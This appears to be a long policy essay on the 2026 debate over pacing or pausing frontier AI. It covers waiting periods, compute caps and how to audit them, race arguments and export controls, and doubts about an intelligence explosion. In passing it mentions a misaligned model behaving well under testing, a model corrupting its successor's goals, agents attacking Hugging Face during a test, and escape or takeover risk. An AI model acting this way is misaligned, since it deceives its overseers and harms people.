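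Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic can build AI safely, or why he expects to notice if it can't. This gap is serious because a misaligned model that behaved well during tests would leave the company believing that everything was fine.

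Anthropic also has a lot to lose by stopping. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning that competition and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. Amodei accepts part of this criticism, since he wants legislation and says self-regulation isn't enough.

Another argument against a complete stop is that nobody knows when it would do the most good. The essay *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that pausing too early would hold AI at a stage when safety work achieves little, and keep people from learning when the critical period will come. It favors measures that governments can tighten or loosen, such as a cap that rises over time or a tax with a variable rate. This is a good argument against a single pause of fixed length, but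 a weaker one against Plan A, which has two pauses and a ceiling that governments adjust in between.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Amodei had already signed a more cautious statement, the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". It was published by 1,134 employees of leading AI companies on 28 July 2026, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. Fortune (2026) listed OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment, Anca Dragan, among the others who signed. The number of signatories later passed 1,300.

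The signatories asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules needed to deliberately slow automated AI research, but they did not call for a slowdown. Mowshowitz printed the full text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* and stressed that the signatories wanted to prepare for a possible slowdown. People could sign without agreeing on when superintelligence would arrive or whether it was time to slow down. In its statement of support, OpenAI likewise said only that the world may need to pace AI "at some point in the future".

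According to the letter, every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) gives OpenAI as an example of this pressure. OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks because its Astra model was so good at hacking, but then released Astra even though the outside testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

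Companies may also break the law if they agree among themselves to slow down. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, which US antitrust law may forbid. Existing exemptions for joint research would only partly protect companies. This is one reason Amodei wants the government to help companies coordinate.

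The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes that the government first work out which kinds of automated AI research carry severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move computing power and staff to other work, such as spreading the use of existing AI. The institute's paper by Fist and Khan, *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argues that the United States should start preparing now with measures that would do little harm if the risks turned out to be exaggerated. Someone whose median date for superintelligence is 2040 could support these preparations, since they may still see a real chance of it arriving by 2030.

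### Three ways to slow down

In his second essay, Amodei outlines legislation that would require risk assessments, independent testing, and evaluators who work inside AI companies with roughly the same access as employees. It would also slow development directly, through waiting periods and by making approval depend on safety. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow development by capping computing power for research.

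Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company develops a significantly more capable frontier model, during which the company could not use it to make future models more capable. A government agency could extend the wait. He wants to prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI builds its successor, which builds the next one, without human involvement or understanding. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety work.

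During the wait, researchers keep using the previous model, so how much the wait slows them depends on how much worse that model is than the new one. As an invented example, if the old model makes research 2 times as fast as unaided work and the new one would make it 2.2 times as fast, the company does research about 9% more slowly than it could have. If the figures are 10 and 25 times, it does research 60% more slowly. A waiting period therefore slows progress only a little while AI contributes little to research, and slows it most during a fast takeoff.

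The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written the week after the letter, argues that people who doubt recursive self-improvement will be rapid might accept a waiting period, because they should expect it to change very little. The group suggested a much longer wait of perhaps nine months.

A research compute cap limits the share of a company's computing power that can go to making models more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example in which a company cuts that share from 64% to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. The company can earn money from most of the chips it takes away from research, so a cap may cost it less than leaving those chips idle would.

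Under Dean and Larsen's proposal, companies would regularly report how they use their computing power, and independent auditors would check the reports. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that waiting periods need these checks too, because otherwise a company could use its newest model for forbidden research on unmonitored chips. In a supplement on the proposal's website, Dean and Larsen concede that their basic auditing method isn't robust enough to verify a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They think extra measures could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of a company's total computing power, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research might be using 21%.

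In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, Lifland and Dean (2026) rate caps about as highly as waiting periods, or slightly higher, and would ideally use both. A cap slows research immediately, while a waiting period has more effect later. The AI Futures Project had earlier acknowledged that a fixed cap causes most of its delay while AI is still fairly weak. Extra time is more useful late in a takeoff, when the dangers are greater and AI can help more with safety research.

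**Approval that depends on safety.** Amodei also wants regulators to be able to block companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless their safeguards have improved to match, as La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo de la IA de vanguardia* reports. On 22 November, Pachocki similarly suggested that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to an agreed standard, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. The limits could use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki didn't say what the first limit should be.

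This approach is attractive because it can target the danger more precisely. If a company caught a model trying to give its successor the wrong goals, the company would need to stop using the model until it had fixed the problem, rather than just work more slowly. A regulator could insist on that.

The AI Futures Project said in the summer that a well-run version of this system would be ideal, but it now opposes relying on one. The system requires someone to judge how dangerous a model is, and nobody can yet do that reliably. Companies would press the assessors for favourable results, and a hostile government could use the system to punish a company it disliked. Auditors would find it much easier to check whether a company had kept to a 15% cap.

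### How much delay the tools would buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's forecasting model to estimate how Amodei's proposals would affect the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI). The table also includes Larsen and Dean's rough estimate for a compute cap.

| Measure | Main assumptions | Modelled delay |
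|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | starts in January 2027; covers every small improvement to a model | SAR about 2 months; TED-AI about 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day waiting period | stays in place throughout takeoff | SAR about 2 weeks; TED-AI about 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | other research continues | dangerous capabilities 2 to 3 days |
| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research | starts in January 2027 | intelligence explosion about a year |

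All of these figures come from one group's model. Lifland's are medians of wide distributions, and he calls those for the 60 to 90 day wait highly uncertain. The model also did not predict the recent speed-up at Anthropic, which is a good reason not to rely on it too heavily.

The assumptions about the 60 to 90 day wait are also generous. Congress would have to act within weeks for the rule to start in January 2027. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company might avoid the wait by making many small improvements. But the agency could also lengthen the wait.

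Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same takeoff model and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They didn't build their own model, so their work checks the calculation but offers little independent support for the forecast. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he wants. If delay grew in proportion to the wait, a one-year delay would require a waiting period of almost six months. Their results suggest it would require somewhat more, because the 60-day wait produced less delay per day of waiting than the 14-day wait. Their conclusion is better supported for the waiting period than for the whole package, because a regulator that could block dangerous models might delay them for much longer.

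*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) examines how fast total computing power grows rather than how companies divide it. In its model, halving that growth rate makes the length of tasks AI can complete grow half as fast. A length that doubled every four months would then double every eight. But the model assumes that better software alone can't drive a takeoff, so it is of little use for assessing the kind of runaway progress that worries Amodei.

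Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January so that it could improve security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's model gives a delay of only 2 to 3 days, the smallest figure in the table, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Both could be right, because a product that comes out six weeks late can lose customers while the company's researchers continue finding improvements for the next model.

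Outsiders can't easily check either measure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and that the company decides which work counts as safety research during the 14 days. Anthropic had also described the delay as a risk to investors in the prospectus for its October share listing. The article accepts that the company probably did move something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. La Nación reports that Anthropic has also reassigned more than 100 people from its main capabilities teams to alignment and safety. That may matter more than the delay itself, because extra weeks add little safety if nobody uses them.

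Evaluators inside the company could check much of this. Anthropic has started working with some, but Mowshowitz says AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

### One or two years, or many

Lifland supports much of Amodei's proposed legislation. He mainly disagrees with Amodei about how much time safety work needs and who can provide it. Amodei hopes for an extra year or two and emphasises action by the United States and other democracies. The AI Futures Project wants many years, under an international deal. Amodei also wants to coordinate with China, but Lifland reads the second essay as implying that a domestic slowdown would probably make the risks very small, though he acknowledges that Amodei never says so outright.

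The AI Futures Project doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, even if AI speeds up their work. It also thinks no domestic slowdown could last long enough without letting China overtake the United States. The group would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate Plan A or a halt. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, the group would have American companies resume as slowly as they could while staying ahead.

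Amodei worries about authoritarian states and lost benefits, and he also expects carefully built AI to be one of the best defences against AI that others build carelessly. His plan depends on alignment mostly requiring careful work on models that developers already know how to build.

Slowing American AI development by even one year would use up most or all of the country's lead over China. The AI Futures Project estimated in the summer that China was 4 to 8 months behind, and that it would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted and it could no longer learn from their new models. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is 6 to 7 months behind, but would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work so closely. On these estimates, a one-year American slowdown looks possible, but a two-year slowdown would probably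 require China to slow down as well, or much tighter limits on its access to chips.

Both sides think a year would be worth having. Lifland estimates for the AI 2040 scenarios that domestic regulation raises the chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI to 45%, from 25% in a race. That still leaves a 55% chance of takeover, which is not very small. Amodei must think that alignment is much easier than Lifland does, or that developers would use the year much better. They would still disagree about how much work alignment needs even if they expected superintelligence a few years later.

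Neither government seemed receptive in September. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that Trump refused to slow down because he wanted to keep the American lead over China, while Beijing dismissed the companies' calls as "fearmongering". This is a problem for Amodei's plan, which needs American legislation, and a bigger one for the AI Futures Project's, which needs both governments to agree.

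Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if it included every relevant country. If Amodei would, his main objection is that China might not take part, and a verified agreement could remove that objection. Mowshowitz suspects that Amodei would refuse even if every relevant country took part.

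## The case for moving faster because superintelligence is near

Amodei rejects a pause partly because he fears an authoritarian state would build powerful AI first. Others see the same fear as a reason to speed up. They argue that superintelligence is a few years away, that it will give its owner decisive power over everyone else, and that nobody can stop work on it in every country. If they are right, someone will build it soon whatever the United States does, and Americans can mainly influence who does. A pause by the more careful side would then help a less careful rival build it first.

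### Aschenbrenner and the 2027 date

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known version of this argument in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays. Fortune (2025) compares it to the "Long Telegram", in which the diplomat George Kennan tried to alert the American elite to the Soviet threat.

Aschenbrenner got his date by extending trends. In "From GPT-4 to AGI", the first chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he estimated that computing power was growing about threefold a year and that better algorithms were having the same effect as another threefold increase. Combined, these gains come to about tenfold a year, or 10,000-fold over four years. The step from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years, so he expected another step of that size by 2027 and called AGI by then "strikingly plausible".

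In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of Situational Awareness, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War, because AI would fit decades of military research into a few years. Iraq's army was about as large as the coalition's, but its weapons were 20 to 30 years behind. In the 100-hour ground war, the coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead in superintelligence could even defeat a nuclear deterrent, with sensors that find submarines and tiny drones that sabotage missiles.

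A one-year lead would be worth 25 years of weapons research only if AI made that research 25 times as fast. *AI 2040* assumes this speedup for AI software research once a Superhuman AI Researcher exists. Weapons would probably improve more slowly, since someone has to build and test them.

The size of this advantage depends on how fast takeoff is, so it would be as large in 2040 as in 2027 if takeoff were equally fast. The date matters because it affects who will be ahead when takeoff starts. In 2024 Aschenbrenner thought the United States was ahead but about to throw its lead away. China could already make chips that cost only two to three times as much as Nvidia's for the same performance, and had added roughly as much electricity capacity in a decade as the United States has in total. Security at American AI companies was so poor that China could steal their algorithms. He expected the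 key breakthroughs to leak within 12 to 24 months and wanted the companies locked down before then.

He also wants time for safety work, and thinks developers may have to stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion. But he expects them to be able to do so only if they have a big lead. He calls a safety treaty "fanciful" because the incentive to cheat would be too strong. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a few secret ones would have made little difference. If a few months' lead in AI is decisive, one secret project could determine who wins. He would therefore offer China a deal only once it was clear that the United States would win. The United States would share some of the benefits and promise non-interference in exchange for limits on who may build superintelligence.

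### The national project

In "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the US government will be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. The government might not nationalize the companies, which could instead merge more or less voluntarily and work for it as Boeing does. He says his main claim is a prediction, but he also calls the project the only sane option. He doubts that a private company could keep out Chinese spies, and he doesn't want a chief executive to command what may be the most powerful weapon in the world.

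His case for a project over ordinary regulation depends on how fast AI develops. He accepts that regulation may work if AI develops more slowly, but thinks it would fail in a year when the situation changed every week. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2040 after a gradual takeoff could agree with everything he says about espionage and still prefer regulation.

A congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project for AGI". *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists about how to carry out such a project, and warns that it would be hard to set up and secure. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes seven safety features for a government-run project. These features would be useful even to people who think such a project is a bad idea but expect one anyway.

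Lawfare pointed out in 2024 that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis, and urged policymakers to examine his assumptions closely. His financial interest is a reason to check the trend lines, but it doesn't make them wrong.

### Who argues from a near date

Amodei made a narrower argument in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025 after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at lower cost. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things in 2026 or 2027. Building it would take millions of chips, which American companies would certainly have. If China had them too, the world would be "bipolar", and China might pull ahead by putting more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China didn't, the United States and its allies would have such AI to themselves, at least for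 a while, and might make their lead last by using AI to build better AI. He thought only well-enforced export controls could keep millions of chips out of China.

This argument depends on a near date, because China only has to be short of chips for the next few years. But it supports slowing China down much more than speeding America up. A year later, Semafor reported that Amodei thought world-changing AI could be two years away and wanted democracies to move carefully but fast enough to outpace autocracies. By September 2026 he was asking the industry to slow down. People who want to pace development and people who want to race can both support export controls to widen America's lead, which would give American companies more time to spend on safety.

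Donald Trump's argument is mostly about international rivalry. Time's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* quotes him calling DeepSeek's model a "wake-up call", and in September 2026 he refused to slow down because he wanted to keep the American lead. Both positions make sense whether superintelligence arrives in 2027 or 2045.

Trump's chip policy fits poorly with a belief that superintelligence is near. In December 2025 he announced that the government would license sales to China of the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip, though not its best. According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), China may buy up to half as many as American customers do, and the US government takes 25% of the sale price. If Trump shared Amodei's date for superintelligence and his view of chips, he would have little reason to allow these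 sales. Jake Sullivan, Joe Biden's national security adviser, called the decision "nuts".

Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* lists Sullivan among those in Washington who believe that AGI is near, that whoever reaches it first will probably win, and that chips are America's great advantage. Sullivan is less certain in his own writing. He and Tal Feldman treat superintelligence as one possibility and a long plateau as another in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, reprinted by Kritik Bakis as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They recommend something like a Manhattan Project only if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy, and China is racing towards it.

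### When export controls are worth having

ICLE, a law and economics research centre, calls disagreement over timelines fundamental to the debate about chip export controls (ICLE, 2025). If transformative AI arrives within two or three years, China will have to rely on the chips it already has, the few it can import and the weaker ones it makes. Even if it copied the best American models, it could run far fewer copies of them. If transformative AI takes ten years or more, China will probably have built its own chip industry by then. Export controls would have shut American companies out of a large market and given China a stronger reason to replace their chips.

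Brookings applied this reasoning to the H200 in February 2026. It accepted that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were imminent, but argued that progress from scaling had "hit a wall" and that Trump was therefore right to relax the controls. The claim about scaling is much harder to defend given METR's evidence that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed. A reader who accepts Brookings' reasoning but expects superintelligence by 2030 should want tighter controls.

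If superintelligence is very near, some policies may take effect too late to matter. *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this is true of new chip factories if AI takes off before 2028. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and took about five years to produce chips there. Export controls work faster, but a chip still makes little difference until a company has installed it and trained a model with it. If superintelligence were less than a year away, the chips already in data centres would largely decide the race, and a new export ban would change little.

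New controls are therefore most valuable if superintelligence is several years away. One commenter on the post, who works on chip policy, thinks controls matter most if superintelligence arrives between 2025 and 2035, and that China could largely catch up in chip manufacturing later. He notes that if the United States had ten times as much computing power as China, it could run ten times as many AI agents even if their models were equally good. After the discussion, the post's author accepted that export controls probably matter, though production policy still might not.

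Controls can still have value for a forecaster with a late median. The illustrative forecaster with a median of 2030 gives superintelligence about an 85% chance of arriving by the end of 2035, while the one with a median of 2040 gives it about a 29% chance. If controls helped only until then, the second forecaster would think them about a third as likely to prove useful as the first would. That chance might still justify controls that imposed little burden.

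Nobody knows how long China needs to catch up. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping he was leading an effort to make China more than 70% self-sufficient in semiconductors by 2028. An expert quoted in the article says that date "is not credible" for the most advanced chips. Aschenbrenner thought China could compensate for inferior chips by spending more, while Amodei thought Chinese chips wouldn't be competitive any time soon.

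Smuggling weakens export controls even in the short term. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says smuggling is reportedly widespread, and argues that chips are no longer a permanent chokepoint. Amodei argues that China can hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $100 billion. If he is right, smugglers could supply a company like DeepSeek but not a national effort to build superintelligence.

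### How racing could backfire

Aschenbrenner considers a two-year lead healthy and says a two-month lead would leave no margin for safety. Estimates from the AI Futures Project and ChinaTalk put China 4 to 8 months behind. Aschenbrenner thinks developers may need a six-month delay, which would use up most or all of that lead.

Moving faster doesn't necessarily give the United States more time for safety work. Suppose China is six months behind and both countries double their speed. China then needs only three months to reach today's American level. The technological gap is the same, but American researchers have half as long to study a dangerous model before China has one like it. They gain time only if the United States accelerates more than China does, and American advances also speed up China through copying and theft.

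Racing could also persuade China to try harder. Sullivan and Feldman think Beijing's decision whether to race will depend partly on how fast it believes AI is progressing, and that China would probably start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. An openly declared American project would strongly suggest that superintelligence was close. Aschenbrenner replies that China will notice anyway once AI companies are worth trillions of dollars. That is plausible, but if superintelligence were only three years away, even a year's difference in when China noticed would matter.

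China might also attack the project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang called this possibility Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argued that if one country came close to a decisive advantage, its rivals would sabotage its AI development, and that fear of sabotage could keep every country from reaching that point. Aschenbrenner also expects countries to have a strong incentive to disable each other's data centres before one of them gets too far ahead.

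Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, doubt that such threats would keep the peace for long. Each side would have to see what the other was building and be able to stop it before the other gained a decisive advantage. Security would have to keep out terrorists but not a rival government. A national project with the security Aschenbrenner wants would make sabotage harder, but it would also leave China less sure how close the United States was, so China might attack early to be safe.

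Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and they rate four possible futures by how much of each risk they involve.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Private development with little regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
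| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

"Lock-in" here includes a permanent authoritarian regime, the outcome Aschenbrenner most wants to prevent. He fears that a dictator with AI police and soldiers could never be overthrown. Barnett and Scher think an American project could lead to something similar.

These ratings are the judgements of Barnett and Scher, who favour a halt, and they assume that each scenario happens. Barnett and Scher list "difficult to implement" as a drawback of the halt, but their risk ratings don't include the chance that governments try for one and fail. Someone who thinks a halt would soon collapse will therefore learn little from the "low" ratings in the top row.

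### What a rival would do during a pause

Barnett and Scher, like Aschenbrenner, think superintelligence might arrive in the 2020s, so the expected date can't explain why they want to stop AI development while he wants to win the race to superintelligence. Their most important disagreement is about what a rival would do if the United States stopped.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on this. Let *r* be the chance that a rival builds superintelligence during an American pause. Let *s* be the chance of a good outcome if the United States races, *p* the chance if it pauses and no rival gets there first, and *v* the chance if a rival does. Pausing is better when

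*r* < (*p* − *s*) / (*p* − *v*)

With invented values of *s* = 0.5, *p* = 0.7 and *v* = 0.2, pausing is better if *r* is below 40%. If *s* is 0.25, Lifland's estimate of the chance of avoiding an AI takeover in a race, pausing is better if *r* is below 90%. People who think alignment is very hard can therefore support a pause even if they expect China to keep going. People who are more hopeful about alignment need some confidence that China won't keep going or can't get far.

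For a pause of a given length, *r* is higher when superintelligence is near. If superintelligence is a year away and China is six months behind, China could build it during an 18-month American pause. If superintelligence is 14 years away, China could overtake the United States during the same pause, but it would still be more than a decade from superintelligence, and the United States could try to catch up. People who expect superintelligence soon can therefore find a unilateral pause especially dangerous, even though they also have the most urgent reason to want more time.

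The AI Futures Project thinks *r* would be low for a short pause because Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, and it wants inspections to keep *r* low for longer. Aschenbrenner thinks China could steal what it needs, would mobilize its industry once it saw the stakes, and would break any agreement. These assumptions about China matter a lot. Sullivan and Feldman think the United States could comfortably slow down on its own if superintelligence is achievable and hard to copy but China isn't racing.

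China's response to the H200 offer is weak evidence that it wasn't racing at full speed in early 2026. Brookings reports that China approved only some imports, with limits meant to protect its push for self-reliance. A government that expected superintelligence within two years and was determined to build it first would probably have bought every chip it could get.

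## The case that a pause is premature because superintelligence is far off

Many people who oppose a pause say superintelligence is far off. They may mean that nobody will build it for decades, that very capable AI could come soon but will take decades to change the economy, or that AI will automate much of AI research without setting off an intelligence explosion. By contrast, Christiano, who wants to pause, and Aschenbrenner, who wants to race, both think superintelligence could be only a few years away.

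A person can hold one of these views and reject the others. Ramez Naam, for example, expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has, and doubts only that there will be an intelligence explosion. Each view gives a different reason not to pause, so evidence against one may not weaken the others.

### Decades until superintelligence

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Cal Newport sides with critics who think AI progress is stalling well short of superintelligence. He calls AI "a technology like any other". In 2025 the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan claimed that the idea of imminent AGI had been disproven. *Yes, AI Continues to Make Rapid Progress* disputed his claim.

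If Newport is right, a pause now would achieve very little. If superintelligence were due at the end of 2040 and every frontier company paused for all of 2027, it would arrive at the end of 2041 instead, and safety researchers would have spent the extra year on models 14 years older than the dangerous ones. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have been nearly useless for the same reason. A pause now would harm the companies and their customers immediately.

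AI's mathematical results in 2026 are strong evidence against a general stall in progress, but much weaker evidence that AI will soon beat the best experts at virtually everything. Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, from late November, reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the machine-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Computers can check proofs automatically, so AI can practise mathematics almost without limit. Writing has no such test, and Mowshowitz reports that AIs are still "remarkably bad" at it.

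In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They think AI should be compared with people who are using AI, and that it will rarely be much more capable than such people. They make two testable predictions, that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

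They accept that chess is an exception, because a player with a chess program can hardly do better than copy its moves. The crucial question is therefore how many other fields will become like chess. If AI clearly beat trained teams at forecasting elections, that would be strong evidence against their view.

### Powerful AI with slow effects

Narayanan and Kapoor say their main argument would hold even if progress in AI methods could be "arbitrarily sped up", because the benefits and risks of AI come mostly from using it. Before a new method changes anything, somebody has to turn it into a product, and then people and organisations have to change how they work.

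Past technologies took decades to get through those steps. Electric motors did little to raise factory productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings around production lines and retrain their workers. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers could let them learn on real roads only as fast as safety allowed. One company's tool for predicting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Its developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help to spot a case early.

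They also point out that AI can have many users who each use it only a little. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

Several people who take AI very seriously agree that its effects are slow. Noah Smith, an economics blogger, wrote in 2026 that AGI or superintelligence "is certainly here" but that the world remains much the same. The economist Luis Garicano told Mounk, in *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, that AI is probably as big a revolution as the industrial one. He still expects less growth than Silicon Valley does, because a company could invent many cancer drugs and then have to wait years for clinical trials. Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, calls the broader economy "almost remarkably unchanged". He thinks large changes will depend on how well AI agents work together,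 which most benchmarks don't measure, and expects the effects to appear in wages before employment.

The AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that adoption is already fast. It cites a 2024 study in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year, and a survey in which 62% of programmers said they used AI to help write code. These figures show that people will use AI in serious work without waiting decades, but they only partly answer Narayanan and Kapoor because they don't measure how much of that work AI does.

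Another reply is that the labour market is the wrong thing to focus on. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether jobs will be unrecognisable in 2035. Her greater concern is whether AI might change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology has.

The more serious difficulty for the pause debate is that some dangers can arise without anyone outside an AI company adopting its models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July during a test, before any hospital or law firm had to decide whether to trust them. AI companies are also the quickest to use their own new models, and they use them to build the next ones. Slow adoption elsewhere gives governments more time to deal with unemployment, but not necessarily with a model that escapes from a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave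 military AI out of their analysis, so they don't answer Aschenbrenner's argument about a decisive military advantage.

Slow adoption also reduces the economic loss from a pause. If businesses need decades to make good use of AI, they could keep gaining from existing models while AI companies stopped building new ones. James Pethokoukis, who doubts the explosive growth in *AI 2040*, overlooks this when he attacks its plan in *FP! Week In Review #41*, from the newsletter Faster, Please! If growth will be much slower than the scenario's average of 100% a year through 2037, waiting also sacrifices less growth over the next few years.

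### Automated research without an explosion

A long gap between automated research and superintelligence needs an explanation, and Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, offers one.

Naam starts with OpenAI's records of its own research. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, its models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. Over the first seven months of 2026, the longest tasks they could complete 80% of the time were ones that would take a person about 15 minutes. An extrapolation from benchmarks put that length at about four hours for one of OpenAI's models, 16 times as long, and the *AI 2027* scenario had forecast about 11 hours, 44 times as long. Naam acknowledges that the tasks aren't the same, but thinks the gap is far too big for that to explain it. Anthropic reported that its models collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks and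 completed none entirely on their own.

Small failure rates add up over a long project. Suppose an AI succeeds 86% of the time at tasks that take a person about 15 minutes. It would complete a five-hour project made up of 20 such tasks only about 5% of the time, assuming that failures are independent and nobody corrects them. An automated researcher would have to manage projects that take weeks or months. But the same arithmetic means that performance on long projects can improve suddenly. At 99% per task, the AI would complete the five-hour project 82% of the time. AI that can notice and fix its own mistakes would do better still, so AI that is limited to 15-minute tasks today might soon handle much longer ones.

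Naam also argues that each advance takes more work than the last. This has happened in other industries. According to *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, doubling the density of computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

Garicano and Imas find something similar in AI in a November 2026 post, which Smith (2026) summarises in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but show that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of AI improving itself and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

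However, progress doesn't have to slow when new ideas get harder to find. Chip density kept doubling because the industry kept adding researchers. If AI companies can add automated researchers much faster than chip makers could hire people, progress could speed up even while each researcher achieves less.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Wu, 2026) states the condition for an explosion more exactly. It describes each link in the feedback loop between AI and AI research by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of these elasticities.

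In a simplified version, call that product *g*. An improvement of one unit leads to a further improvement of *g*, which leads to another of *g*², and so on. If *g* is less than 1, the total is

1 + *g* + *g*² + … = 1 / (1 − *g*)

If *g* is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and progress sustains itself.

Naam estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which in this version puts *g* between 0.1 and 0.2. Feedback would then add only about 11% to 25% to each improvement. At *g* = 0.9, feedback would still not cause an explosion, but it would make each improvement ten times as large. Governments might then have almost as little time to react as in an explosion.

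Based on a rough calculation, Wu agrees that the loops aren't yet strong enough, but they seem to be getting stronger. Wu also separates narrow from broad capabilities, because AI might get better at AI research benchmarks without getting better at most other valuable work.

Tom Reed makes a stronger version of this point in *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026). He suspects that nobody can get good at solving problems without access to those problems, and that AI can get that access only through slow, expensive work in the real world. If Reed is right, a data centre's automated researchers could become superb at AI research and still be poor generals or surgeons. They might still be dangerous, because an AI that was superb at hacking and AI research could do enormous damage without those other skills.

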